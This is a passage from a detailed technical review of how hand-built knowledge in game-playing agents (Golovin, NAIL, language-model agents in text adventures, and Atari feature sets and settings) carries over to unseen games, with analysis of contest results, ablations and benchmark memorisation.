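CARL and NAIL both beat Golovin with what the organisers, Atkinson and colleagues, considered less domain-specific knowledge. They gave battle mode as an example of Golovin's domain-specific knowledge, and wrote that it was "possible" that this knowledge had overfitted to the games its designers used.

The comparison with CARL does little to support this. CARL's advantage was only 0.14 points, and CARL was run only once because the BYU agents often failed to start a game or froze the computer. Golovin's average varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.09, and CARL's single run could easily have been lucky by a similar amount.

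The other three designed agents offer a rough comparison. They have no battle mode, yet they lost between 26% and 31% of their scores on the unseen games. Had Golovin lost 29%, their average, it would have scored 1.69%, about the same as random play. It actually scored 0.24 percentage points lower, and only that difference needs an explanation specific to Golovin. Over 20 games, the difference amounts to 4.8% of the points in one game. A single point in Zork III, which has a maximum of seven, is worth 14%.

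Golovin's lead on the larger set also depends on a few games. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) lists the maximum scores of 33 of the 56 games, so the raw scores for those games can be turned into percentages. Balances, Library, Omniquest and Zork III together add 1.08 points to Golovin's average lead over random play. The whole lead is only 0.69 points, so Golovin scored lower than random play on average over the other 52 games. Random play did much better in Detective and Ludicorp, which together reduce Golovin's lead by 0.43 points.

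Golovin's average lead over random play fell by 0.90 points from the set of 56 games to the 20 unseen games. The lead varied from game to game with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If it varied as much on the unseen games, the standard error of the change would be about 1.3 points. The choice of games could therefore explain the whole fall, even though Golovin's deficit on these 20 games was fairly consistent from run to run.

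Golovin did better on games its designers are known to have used, but this may not be a sign of overfitting. All four games that accounted for its lead were in the set of 50 that its designers had used. On the 16 games known to be in both sets, Golovin led random play by an average of 2.9 points, while on the other 40 it trailed by 0.2, almost exactly its deficit in the contest. However, these 16 are known only because Kostka and colleagues listed the games in which Golovin or BYU-Agent had scored, so they are games in which a designed agent can earn points. NAIL's lead was also larger on them, at 4.6 points compared with 1.0 on the rest, even though its designers had used all 56.

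Even if Golovin did overfit to those games, battle mode isn't necessarily the cause. Battle mode may well have helped in Zork III, where Golovin averaged 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 for random play and 0.3 for CARL, but NAIL averaged 1.8 without one. In Zork I, where fights are among the obstacles that stop agents underground, Golovin averaged 7.2 points, CARL 9.1 and NAIL 10.3. These agents may seldom have reached the fights, so these scores are weak evidence of how useful battle mode is once a fight starts.

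Golovin also had a fault unrelated to fighting, which was that it stopped playing after failing to read the game's score ten times in a row. It looked for a sentence such as "You have so far scored 50 out of a possible 1500", but some games word this differently, for example by telling players what they would score if they stopped now. Atkinson and colleagues found that Golovin abandoned many games with valid scores for this reason, but they did not report how many of the 20 games it abandoned.

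If Golovin got zero in the games it abandoned and would otherwise have done as well in them as in the rest, three abandoned games would be enough to explain why it fell below random play, and eight would explain the whole drop from 2.37%. The score reader is a hand-written rule that failed in unfamiliar games, so it is an example of built-in knowledge that did not carry over. But that knowledge was about how games word their scores rather than how to win fights.

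An experiment with longer runs supports the same conclusion. Battle mode would most obviously do harm by wasting turns on useless attacks, and an agent with more turns should be able to make up for that. Golovin's score rose from 0.99% in 100 steps to 1.45% in 1,000, but was still 1.44% in 10,000. Wasted turns therefore can't have held it back at 1,000 steps, unless the agent was stuck in endless fights. The fault in the score reader could explain the flat score, since a program that has already quit can't use extra steps, but so could an agent running out of useful commands. Battle mode could still have done lasting damage, for example by killing a character the player needs later, but nobody has reported that it did.

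### The experiment that would have settled it

The organisers could have run Golovin with and without battle mode on both the designers' games and the 20 unseen ones. If battle mode raised the score on the designers' games but not on the unseen ones, its benefit would have failed to carry over. If it helped equally on both sets, something else would have caused Golovin's drop. Both versions would play the same games, so the comparison would need no random baseline and would avoid the problem of the different random agents.

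Some preparation would have made the result clearer. The score reader needed repair first, because battle mode cannot affect a game that Golovin has quit. The version without battle mode should have had its other settings retuned on the original 20 tuning games, because those settings were chosen for the version with battle mode. Someone should also have marked which unseen games contain fights before seeing any scores. As in the earlier break-even calculation, the value of a fight rule depends on how many games suit it. If only two or three of the 20 contained fights, an average benefit near zero would reflect the choice of games more than the quality of the rule.

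A record of every time battle mode started would have shown whether Golovin was fighting enemies or attacking bystanders. A third version could have started battle mode only when the game's text described an attack. If this version did well on the unseen games and the original did not, the advice to keep attacking would be sound, and the problem would be that the original started battle mode at the wrong times.

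Ten runs of each version would have been enough to measure the effect on these 20 games. With Golovin's standard deviation of 0.09 between runs, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.04 points, so a gain or loss of 0.1 points would probably have been visible. Supporting a claim about text adventures in general would take many more games, because results vary so much from game to game.

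The organisers could have run a basic ablation, comparing Golovin with and without battle mode. Kostero had published the agent's code in *AI for Text Adventures*, including a script that runs it on a set of games. The organisers had already completed ten runs with battle mode. Ten more without it would have taken at most 200,000 steps, a tenth of the budget for the runs in which they gave Golovin 10,000 steps per game.

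## Which command lists and modules carried over to unseen text adventures?

The knowledge that carried over best was that players in nearly all text adventures can move by compass direction, pick things up and examine them. A longer list of verbs helped only if the agent could also judge which command to try first. The separate modules of NAIL, which won the 2018 contest, were evaluated only on development games, so most of the evidence comes from comparing whole agents.

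### Four built-in vocabularies

The agents in the contest had vocabularies of very different sizes.

| Agent | Built-in vocabulary | Source | Choice of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 8 commands | Contest organisers | At random |
| BYU-Agent | About 100 verbs | Wikipedia, then human play-testers | Tries matching verbs on each noun |
| NAIL | 561 verbs and 10 two-object templates | Hand-curated list | Most probable phrase first |
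| Golovin | About 250,000 command patterns | Walkthroughs, tutorials and decompiled games | At random, weighted by score |

Atkinson and colleagues describe how BYU-Agent's designers took the 1,000 most common verbs in Wikipedia. Play-testers then kept those that were useful in a variety of text adventures.

The vocabulary sizes are not directly comparable, because NAIL can combine each of its verbs with any object, while many of Golovin's patterns are complete commands, such as "kill man with sword", usable only when the scene contains a similar noun. Even so, the contest rankings did not match vocabulary size. NAIL came first, the random agent came second with eight commands, and Golovin beat only BYU-Agent.

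Atkinson and colleagues thought the eight commands did well because they are simple and work in almost every game. They suspected that the older agents had spent too many steps on larger vocabularies and on strategies that suit fewer situations.

### Covering the right command without running out of steps

An agent needs the right verb on its list and must try it before running out of steps. To see which verbs players need, Hausknecht and colleagues extracted 20,263 commands from walkthroughs of 188 games while working on NAIL. More than 90% of the commands were one or two words long. They contained 530 different verbs, but the 100 most common accounted for 95% of all commands.

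An agent with only those 100 verbs would get far in many games, but probably not to the end. The average walkthrough has 108 commands, so about five of them need a less common verb, and missing just one can block the rest of a game. The other 430 verbs make up the remaining 5% of commands, so each is on average about 80 times rarer than a verb in the top 100.

Covering these rare verbs can take many steps. In a room with five objects, trying 100 verbs on each object takes 500 steps. Trying NAIL's 561 verbs takes 2,805, almost three times the contest's step limit for a whole game. NAIL's ten templates for two objects, such as "put x in y", add another 200 commands, because five objects form 20 ordered pairs.

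If only one of these roughly 3,000 commands earns a point, an agent that tries them in random order needs about 1,500 steps on average to find it. If the agent can rank the commands so that the useful one is usually among the first 30, it can usually move on without trying the rest. A long list therefore wastes steps mainly when the agent has no good way to order it.

Without a hand-made list, the choice is far larger. Jericho, the collection of games used to develop NAIL, is also a program that lets agents play those games. It can extract from each game the words the game recognises and its command templates, which have up to two blanks. A typical game has about 200 templates and 700 words, which gives

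200 × 700² = 98 million

possible commands. Free choice of any four words would give 700⁴, or about 240 billion. In the published version of the Jericho paper, Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that as few as ten commands may be valid at a given step, meaning that the game accepts them and they change something in its world. An agent choosing at random from 98 million would find one of those ten about once in ten million steps.

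### How NAIL chooses a command

NAIL is short for Navigate, Acquire, Interact and Learn. It consists of modules that compete for control. Each module reports its eagerness, a number between 0 and 1, and the most eager one issues commands until it gives up control. The others cannot interrupt it, so Hausknecht and colleagues designed the modules to do many short tasks. In a new location, they usually act in this order:

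1. The Hoarder types "take all" and records the objects that the game names in its reply.
2. The Examiner picks out the nouns in the description and types "examine" followed by each one. If the game does not recognise an object, NAIL never tries to use it.
3. The Interactor combines the recorded objects with the 561 verbs and ten templates, ranks the resulting commands and tries the most probable first.
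4. The Navigator leaves for another location. It chooses from twelve movement commands and gives priority to directions that the description mentions.

The Interactor ranks commands with a simple language model, which estimates how common a phrase is from 1.5 billion short word sequences in web page titles. It puts "turn on the light" above "look behind the curtain", and puts "turn on the curtain" last, so the designers did not have to specify which verbs suit which objects.

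The same ranking determines when NAIL leaves a room. The Interactor's eagerness depends on the probability of the next command on its list, so it falls as the module works through the list. The Navigator's eagerness is always low, so it takes over only once the remaining commands are improbable enough. As a result, NAIL rarely spends steps on the worst of its 3,000 options.

All the modules depend on a validity detector, a text classifier that estimates from the game's reply whether a command worked. Hausknecht and colleagues trained it on 1,337 replies to successful commands and 705 replies to failed ones. It gives "You can't go that way" a success probability of 0 and "The grating opens" 0.9998. It is less reliable with unusual text, giving 0.94 to "The gentle tapping sounds again", which seems to describe only background noise. The detector also counts a command that worked as successful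 even if it will probably kill the player.

NAIL stores what it learns in a knowledge graph, which records places, objects and the connections between them. The graph includes a map, the inventory, every command NAIL has tried in each location and any words the game has rejected. The designers wrote in the expected effects of common commands. For example, after a successful "take", NAIL moves the object from the location to the inventory in its graph.

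A few modules handle particular situations. One types "turn on" when the text contains "pitch black" or "too dark to see". Others answer yes-or-no questions, restart the game after a death or follow hints such as "You'll have to get out of bed first". If no other module has an action to propose, a fallback called the Idler combines hundreds of common verb phrases with nearby objects.

### What each module added

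Hausknecht and colleagues measured what the modules contributed by starting with none and adding them one at a time. With no modules, NAIL could only type "look", but it still scored a little because some games award points at the start.

| Module added | Completion (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | n/a |
| Navigator | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Hoarder | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Examiner | 2.6 | 1.0 |
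| Interactor | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Idler | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Specialised modules | 3.7 | 0.03 |

The specialised modules have the narrowest triggers and added the least. Their average gain was 0.03 percentage points, which adds up over all 56 games to less than 2% of the points in a single game and could easily be noise. Their main purpose was to stop NAIL from getting stuck, which may matter a great deal in a few games but hardly affect the average.

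The gains depend on the order in which Hausknecht and colleagues added the modules. The Interactor can do little without the objects that the Examiner finds, so adding it first would probably have produced a smaller gain.

NAIL's designers used all 56 games during development and studied them closely. For each game, they listed the locations, objects and commands that NAIL needed to earn its first point. In Balances, for example, the list includes searching some furniture and then a pile of oats. They tracked these lists over 32 versions of the program to find the parts that needed work. If NAIL often failed at the key commands, they took this to mean that the Interactor might need different verbs. The 561 verbs and the rules around them may therefore suit these 56 games better than others.

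The contest roughly indicates how much of the gain carried over. On the development games, the Navigator and the Hoarder together reached 1.6%, about the same as random play at 1.68%, which makes sense because the random agent also mostly moves around and picks things up. NAIL's lead of 2.04 points over random play must have come almost entirely from examining and using objects and from the fallback.

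On the 20 unseen contest games, NAIL's lead was only 0.90 points. If moving and collecting again did about as well as random play, the other modules still helped, but less than half as much as on the development games. Twenty games are too few for a precise estimate. Running the same ablation on these games would have measured the modules' contribution directly.

### Less knowledge, or knowledge that suits more games?

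Atkinson and colleagues say NAIL used less domain-specific knowledge than Golovin, but this is doubtful if knowledge is measured by how much work people did by hand. NAIL's designers curated 561 verbs, labelled 2,042 game replies, wrote out the effects of common commands and added rules for darkness, restarts and hints. Golovin's designers collected most of their patterns automatically, as Kostka and colleagues describe, though they wrote the filtering conditions and chose the five fighting verbs themselves.

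NAIL's knowledge suits more games because most of it concerns how players and games communicate, not what happens in the story. Hausknecht and colleagues observed that many popular games accept similar commands and give the same stock replies when a command fails. A rule about those replies can be useful in a detective story or a space adventure, even one without combat, where a rule about fighting would not help.

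NAIL's knowledge also does less harm when it does not apply. A failed "examine" command uses one step and then keeps NAIL from wasting more steps on that object. The module for darkness does nothing until the game mentions darkness. Golovin's battle mode, by contrast, can repeat a useless attack several times. In the earlier break-even formula, NAIL's rules tend to have a high p, the share of games they suit, and a low c, the harm they do in the rest.

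However, the steps used for examining add up. On the development games, 26% of NAIL's commands were "examine", compared with 8% for CARL, 2% for Golovin and 0.2% for BYU-Agent. When Atkinson and colleagues allowed only 100 steps per unseen game, NAIL completed 0.95% and Golovin 0.99%. NAIL's large lead appeared only in the 1,000-step runs. If the step limit is low enough, the benefits of careful examination may not make up for the steps it uses.

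It is unclear from the contest which of NAIL's features was decisive, because NAIL differs from Golovin in several ways at once. Its verbs, ranking model, validity detector and map are different, and it has no battle mode. Testing NAIL's modules with Golovin's patterns, or the reverse, would separate the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of the method for choosing commands.

### What Jericho gives a learning agent

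Hausknecht and colleagues also built Jericho to support reinforcement learning. To make the games easier to learn, Jericho offers optional aids, which they call handicaps:

- the location description, inventory and score at every step;
- the game's own templates and vocabulary;
- the game's internal record of where every object is;
- a list of the commands that are valid at the current step.

To build the list of valid commands, Jericho saves the game, fills a template with objects that are present, and runs the resulting command. If the game's internal record of objects changes, Jericho adds the command to the list. It then restores the saved game and repeats the process for every template and combination of objects.

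These aids give the agent knowledge about the specific game it is playing. They can reveal things the player has not yet discovered. In one example from Microsoft Research, the list contained "take off watch" although the game's text had not mentioned a watch. An agent that relies on the list is also limited to the games Jericho supports, because Jericho can detect changes in the world only in those games.

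The list of valid commands made a large difference. Hausknecht and colleagues compared two learning agents on 32 games. DRRN, which chose commands from the list, completed 10.7% on average. Template-DQN, which used the list only as a guide during training and had to compose commands from the templates and vocabulary, completed 6.1%. NAIL completed 4.9% with none of the aids and no practice, although its designers had developed it on many of these games. Random play completed 1.8%. Both learning agents trained on each game they played, so their scores don't measure performance on unseen games.

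### An agent that could not read

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, tested how much DRRN used the meaning of the text. For an observation o and a possible command a, DRRN estimates the total future reward as

Q(o, a) = g(f₁(o), f₂(a))

where f₁ and f₂ turn text into lists of numbers and g combines them into one estimate. Normally DRRN learns all three functions, so similar sentences tend to get similar numbers. In the altered version, a hash function turned each text into a code, and the code determined a fixed list of random numbers. Two descriptions that differed by a single word then had nothing in common. The agent could recognise a text it had seen before, but could not tell what it meant.

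After 100,000 steps of practice on each of 12 games, the agent with hashed text did slightly better than the normal version, completing 25% on average compared with 21%. It scored 51.9 points in Pentari, where the normal version scored 26.5, and did worse only in Zork I. A third version, which received the normal text of the commands but only the name of the current location, completed 12%. An agent evidently needed to tell situations apart but not to understand them.

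Two features of the experiment made this possible. The list of valid commands removed much of the need for language skill, since the agent never had to come up with "open trap door" itself. Each agent was also tested on the game it had practised on, so it could memorise which command to choose in each situation.

Agents with similar scores on a practised game can differ in what they carry over to another, as a small test by Yao and colleagues shows. They took the text-reading parts of agents trained on Zork I, kept them fixed and trained the rest on Zork III for 10,000 steps. The hashed version scored about 0.3 points out of 7, since it had nothing to carry over, and the normal DRRN did even worse. A version that had also learned on Zork I to work out which command led from one description to the next scored about 1 point. Agents trained only on Zork III reached 0.4 after training for ten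 times as long. The test used only one pair of closely related games.

A later paper, *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022), found limits to playing without reading. Gu and colleagues gave DRRN an extra hashed input that identified its location and the latest description of every room it had visited, which raised its average score on six games from 28% to 36%. This input is a form of built-in knowledge because it assumes that text adventures have rooms whose contents matter later. Removing the parts that read text and leaving only the hashed input lowered the average to 21%. The score dropped from 51.2 points to 4.1 in Zork I but hardly changed in Detective.

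The difference from the earlier experiment probably comes from what each hash covers. Yao and colleagues hashed the game's reply, the inventory and the location description separately, so two situations with the same inventory still shared a hash. With a single hash of the whole situation, opening a window made a familiar room look entirely new, and the agent had to relearn the value of every command there.

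### Language models in place of hand-made lists

Language models could suggest commands without a hand-made list or Jericho's aids. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on transcripts of people playing 590 text adventures. The resulting model, CALM, proposed 30 commands based on the latest text, and DRRN learned to choose among them.

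Yao and colleagues tested CALM on 28 games and excluded all transcripts of those games from its training. CALM's agent completed 9.4% of each game on average, compared with 5.6% for NAIL. In 8 of the 28 games, it also scored higher than agents that had Jericho's list of valid commands.

This was a held-out test of the suggested commands but not of the whole agent, because CALM stayed fixed while DRRN trained for a million steps on each test game. NAIL played without any such training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from better suggestions. GPT-2's original training on web pages may also have included walkthroughs of the test games.

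Templates taken from the games remained competitive for some time. In *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (2023), Ryu, Fang and colleagues trained an agent that sometimes tried a random valid command during practice. When tested, it had no list of valid commands and composed its own commands from the game's templates and words. It averaged 33% on ten games, compared with 15% for CALM's agent. Both agents had practised on every game they were tested on.

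Current language models don't need a command list or practice to produce commands that a game accepts. In *TALES*, Cui and colleagues gave models from 2024 to early 2026 only a short prompt. Jericho's games returned an error about the command for 6.9% of commands from models that reason before they answer and 9.7% from models that do not. Finding words that a game accepts is now a minor difficulty compared with working out what to do.

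Smaller models can still benefit from a list. Cui and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on short cooking games, adding the kinds of information that other benchmarks put in their prompts. It scored 18% with the minimal prompt, 28% to 32% with prompts that included command templates (some also gave rules such as "You can only cook meals in the kitchen"), and 39% with a list of valid commands at each step. But the ten best models overall scored between 98.7% and 100% on the same games with the minimal prompt, so a list could barely improve their scores.

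GPT-6 Astra's 24.9% in 100 steps, without any hand-written modules, is almost seven times the 3.7% that NAIL completed on nearly the same games.

### Do language models already know these games?

Jericho's games are heavily documented, and Cui and colleagues say that the leading models "certainly" have substantial knowledge of them. They believe GPT-6 Astra differs from earlier models mainly in its ability to use what it remembers. Earlier models would start on a remembered solution, then get stuck in a loop after a death or an unexpected event. GPT-6 Astra more often returns to the solution and continues.

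The games are still hard for the models despite what they remember. In 29 of the 54 games, GPT-6 Astra never reached the maximum score in five runs of 500 steps, although a walkthrough reaches it within 500 steps in 21 of those 29. Averaged over all the games, walkthroughs reach 95.8% in 500 steps, compared with 66.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 57.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. Either the models remember many solutions only in part, or they have trouble carrying them out.

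*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested how detailed advice about a game affects a model's play. The benchmark consists of 25 games from Infocom, the leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s, and measures progress through essential puzzles instead of the games' own points. Each model played for up to 500 steps, once without hints and once with Infocom's official hint booklet in its prompt. The booklets contain graded and often cryptic hints, not complete solutions.

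With the booklets, GPT-5's progress rose from 37.8% to 70.0%, and it finished five games instead of none. Claude Opus 4.1's progress rose from 33.9% to 68.0%. Although the booklets have existed since the 1980s, these gains suggest that the models did not know the solutions well enough to play from memory, since the hints would have added little if they had.

The same booklets helped weaker models much less. Claude Haiku 3.5 went from 12.3% to 13.4% and Llama 4 Scout from 4.8% to 7.7%, while the strongest models in the study gained more than 30 points. The weakest models could not turn the hints into a working plan, whereas a hand-written rule such as "take all" works equally well for any agent that can type it.

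*TextQuests* and the Jericho part of *TALES* share 17 games, and all the games in *TextQuests* are famous and decades old, so the two benchmarks are not independent evidence about unseen games. Neither includes unpublished games for comparison, whereas researchers had little-known fan-made versions of Pokémon. Cui and colleagues recommend adding newly written games to separate memory from general ability.

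The online post *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a small text adventure with ten rooms, written in April 2026. The player has to collect three keys and use a crank to operate a rotating room. In August, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 was the first to solve it. The model is unlikely to have memorised a solution to such a recent private game. But the same person wrote the game and the agent's harness, so the game was not new to the harness's developer.

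## Do features and settings tuned on a few Atari games work on others?

Many features and settings tuned on a few Atari games work on others, but those that rest on more specific assumptions fail more often. Hand-designed features that recorded colours and their positions helped agents learn in most of the Atari games their designers had not used. Agents using a more elaborate method that looked for moving objects scored no points in several of those games. The usual Atari settings work well across Atari games, but on a set of physical control tasks, an agent that replaced them with adaptive ones did much better on average than an agent that kept them.

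In all these experiments, researchers trained a new agent from scratch on every test game, so only the features and settings carried over.

### Five games for tuning, fifty for testing

The Arcade Learning Environment lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a console released in 1977. When Bellemare and colleagues introduced it, they used five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) to choose their agents' settings. They then trained and scored agents on 50 other games. They let each agent practise a game for 5,000 plays, then switched off learning and averaged its score.

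The method came from Naddaf's 2010 master's thesis, *Game-Independent AI Agents for Playing Atari 2600 Console Games*. Naddaf tuned his agents on four of the same five games, all but Beam Rider. He finished the agents before drawing 50 test games at random from 123 suitable titles, so he could not have picked test games that suited his methods.

The agents all estimated the value of an action a in a situation s by adding up weights:

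Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ + …

Each feature φ describes something about the screen and is usually 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The agent learns the weights θ. After each action it compares its estimate with what happened next,

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. It then shifts the weights of recently active features by an amount proportional to αδ. People choose the features, the learning rate α and the discount γ.

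A sum of this kind cannot represent combinations by itself. If a red object matters only when it is next to the player, the designer has to supply a feature for "red next to player". Much of the built-in knowledge is therefore the designer's choice of which combinations to include.

### How the five feature sets describe a game

Bellemare and colleagues compared five sets of features.

- Basic divides the screen into tiles and records which colours appear in each.
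- BASS does the same with fewer colours, and adds a feature for every pair of tile-and-colour combinations.
- DISCO tries to find the objects on the screen and records their positions and speeds.
- LSH converts the whole screen into short codes, using a method that tends to give similar screens the same code.
- RAM ignores the screen and reads the console's memory, which has only 1,024 bits.

Naddaf's version of BASS divides the screen into 14 × 16 tiles and uses 8 colours, which gives 1,792 basic features and about 1.6 million pairs. BASS assumes that important things differ in colour. In Asterix, the player is green, the objects to collect are red and the enemies are pink, so the agent can learn to move right when it detects a pair such as "green in the centre and red just to the right".

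DISCO involves more steps, the first three of which take place before the agent starts learning:

1. A program plays at random and records the screen. The most frequent colour at each pixel becomes the background.
2. The program removes the background and groups the remaining pixels into connected blobs.
3. It compares blobs in successive frames. If two are close together and similar in shape, it treats them as pictures of the same kind of object. It keeps at most ten kinds, merging similar ones if there are more.
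4. During play, the agent looks for objects of each kind. Its features are their positions, along with the relative position and speed of every pair.

The purpose was to let the agent learn about kinds of object. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, an agent that has learned to avoid one car should avoid all of them. But this works only if the background stays still, the objects belong to a few kinds and their shapes change little between frames. Naddaf took his examples of these regularities from Freeway and Seaquest, both development games.

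### Where DISCO scored nothing

The table gives scores from Bellemare and colleagues for four development games and three unseen ones. The last column is calculated from them.

| Game | Use | Basic | BASS | DISCO | LSH | DISCO as share of BASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Development | 862.3 | 859.8 | 754.6 | 987.3 | 88% |
| Beam Rider | Development | 929.4 | 872.7 | 563.0 | 793.6 | 65% |
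| Freeway | Development | 11.3 | 16.4 | 12.8 | 15.4 | 78% |
| Seaquest | Development | 579.0 | 664.8 | 421.9 | 508.5 | 63% |
| Breakout | Unseen | 3.3 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 75% |
| Q*bert | Unseen | 613.5 | 497.2 | 326.3 | 529.1 | 66% |
| Enduro | Unseen | 111.8 | 129.1 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0% |

DISCO was usable on the development games, though never better than BASS in these four. In Breakout and Q*bert, it trailed BASS by about as much as before, but it failed completely in some other games. In Enduro, a driving game, it scored zero, while the other three screen-based feature sets scored about 100 or more. Bellemare and colleagues also report zeros for DISCO in Battle Zone, River Raid, Time Pilot and Tutankham.

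That pattern looks more like the effect of a change in the kind of game than of luck in choosing settings, which would probably lower scores a little in many games. Naddaf had warned that his way of finding the background would work badly if the background moved. He also classified his 50 test games by whether they met the assumptions behind his features. In 15 of them, including Battle Zone, Enduro, River Raid and Tutankham, the background moved and the objects did not fall into a small number of kinds. When the background moves, the program wrongly detects parts of it as objects, and the features describe things unrelated to the score.

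This explanation is incomplete. Naddaf marked Time Pilot as meeting both assumptions, but DISCO scored zero there too. His earlier version of DISCO learned something in two of the difficult games. In River Raid it scored 789, compared with 564 for random play and 758 for repeating the best single action. In Tutankham it scored 17.3, compared with 4.2 for random play.

Moving backgrounds also did not predict failure across the thesis as a whole. In Naddaf's game-by-game results, DISCO clearly beat both simple baselines in 10 of the 21 games with moving backgrounds, but in only 7 of the 29 with static ones. Naddaf counts four more successes in his summary than he marks game by game, but even if all four were in static games, the success rate would still be higher in games with moving backgrounds. This may be because the baselines score little in those games.

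The learning rate is another possible cause. DISCO adds up the features of all objects of the same kind, so a crowded screen produces larger changes in the weights. A rate that was safe on the development games could make the weights grow out of control in a busier game and leave the agent stuck on one useless action. This would explain how an agent could do worse than random play in River Raid. The published scores do not show which of these faults was responsible.

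DISCO had also shown weaknesses before anyone tested it on unseen games. In Freeway, it split the cars into two kinds and found a third object that did not exist. In Seaquest, it could mistake the moving waterline for an object. In the thesis, it scored lower than random play in Space Invaders, one of the games used to develop it.

Naddaf found that BASS, which assumes that important objects have distinct colours, beat both baselines in 65% of the test games where this was true, but in only 20% of those where it was not. The assumption held in 40 of the 50 games, so it had a high p in the earlier break-even formula.

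### Features that relied on less

Later hand-designed features carried over better than DISCO. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, started from the tiles and colours of the Basic set. They thought that in many games objects' relative positions matter more than their positions on the screen. Their first new set, B-PROS, therefore had features such as "there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel", which count as present wherever on the screen the pair appears.

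An agent can use such features without knowing which pixels form an object. Liang and colleagues thought DISCO did worse mainly because its estimates of object positions were unreliable.

They then added a comparison between the current screen and the one five frames earlier, so that the agent could tell which way things were moving. They also replaced coloured tiles with blobs, connected patches of a single colour. This was a simple form of object detection, without DISCO's attempt to group blobs by kind.

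They tuned their settings on nine games. Their published counts include these nine, but subtracting them shows how often each change helped elsewhere.

| Change | Compared with | Better in development games | Better in other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positions | Basic, BASS, DISCO and LSH | 9 of 9 | 32 of 44 |
| Movement | Relative positions only | 8 of 9 | 32 of 40 |
| Blobs | Both earlier versions | 8 of 9 | 21 of 40 |

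All three changes helped in more than half of the other games, so the knowledge carried over. But each helped less often than in the nine development games, and the drop was largest for blobs. Nine games are too few to measure these drops precisely. Still, a drop for blobs is plausible, because the designers chose how large a gap between pixels to allow within a blob after an informal search on those nine games, and the best gap may well differ from game to game.

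The effect of blobs varied even among the development games. They almost doubled the average score in Q*bert, from 3,609 to 6,947, but halved it in Asterix, from 8,929 to 4,401, perhaps because the method lumped separate objects together.

Liang and colleagues compared the final version with DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learns its own features with a neural network. DQN was the first program to match human players in a large share of Atari games. The median run of Liang and colleagues' agent beat DQN's single published run in 21 of 49 games. They concluded that part of DQN's success came from assumptions built into its network. For example, the network detects the same small patterns anywhere on the screen, and it receives the last four frames together. So a network that learns its own features can still depend on its designers' knowledge of video games.

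### One learning rate for every game

Even an agent with suitable features can fail if its settings do not suit the game. Naddaf's agent that read the console's memory did best in Asterix with a learning rate of 0.3, scoring 545 points, compared with 117 at a rate of 0.00001. In Freeway it did better with the lower rate, averaging 2.3 points at 0.00001 and none at 0.3. Both games were used for development, so any single rate had to be a compromise before testing began.

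He tried two methods that adjust the learning rate automatically, but neither did noticeably better than a fixed rate. Each method had its own settings, such as how quickly to change the rate, and the best values again differed between games. Making a setting adaptive helps only if the new settings that control it are less sensitive than the old one.

Naddaf also showed how much easier it is to write an agent for one game. His three general agents all scored zero in Freeway. He then wrote features for Freeway alone, combining the chicken's height on the screen with the position of each car, and changed the reward to subtract a point for every moment of delay. After 0.1% of the usual training, this agent scored 13.5 points per minute. Neither the features nor the new reward would apply to most other games.

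### Researchers stopped keeping the games apart

Later researchers were inconsistent in separating tuning games from test games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that some chose their settings using the whole collection of games, and some tuned separately for each game. The paper recommended returning to the split because the standard collection had only about 60 games, so methods could easily overfit to it.

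If researchers tune on all the games together, a high average score shows that one set of settings can work across those games, but not that it would work in a game nobody had tried. If they tune separately for each game, a high average doesn't even show that one set can work across the games they tested.

Tuning an agent on some Atari games and testing it on others would not reveal some kinds of overfitting. The original console has no source of randomness, so the same sequence of button presses always has the same result. Machado and colleagues describe the Brute, a program that exploits this by repeating the best sequence it has found, with occasional random changes in search of a better one. In an earlier test, it outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

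The team then added "sticky actions", which gave the console a 25% chance at every time step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's score fell only from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and rose from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders.

The Brute relied on the same actions always producing the same result in a game. That was true of nearly every game in the collection, so testing on more of them would only have made the program look more general. The mathematics test had the same problem, because its held-out questions shared a quirk with the development questions.

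### Four Atari habits and their replacements

By 2019, many researchers had copied design choices from DQN, including reward clipping and action repeats, often without testing alternatives. Hessel and colleagues replaced four of these choices with components that adjust themselves during training. They were partly inspired by AlphaZero, whose designers had removed Go-specific knowledge from an earlier program.

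The first habit is reward clipping, which keeps rewards in a similar range across games so that one learning rate works for all of them. But with clipped rewards, the agent no longer tries to maximise the score. If every reward in a game is larger than 1, clipping makes them all equal, and the agent learns to collect as many as possible, whatever they are worth.

The replacement, PopArt, leaves the rewards alone and rescales the agent's predictions. It tracks the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the returns. The network predicts a normalised value n, and the real prediction is μ + σn. When the statistics change to μ′ and σ′, all the existing predictions would suddenly shift, so PopArt corrects the weight w and the offset b in the network's last layer:

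w′ = wσ/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

For an input x to that layer, the new prediction is μ′ + σ′(w′x + b′). Substituting the two corrections gives the old prediction, μ + σ(wx + b), so the scale can change without altering what the agent has learned.

The second habit is using a fixed discount, γ. The adaptive agent instead learns γ while it plays. It first updates its policy using the current γ, then uses its next stretch of experience to judge that update by the undiscounted sum of rewards. Because the update depends smoothly on γ, the agent can calculate which small change in γ would have made the update better, and it makes that change.

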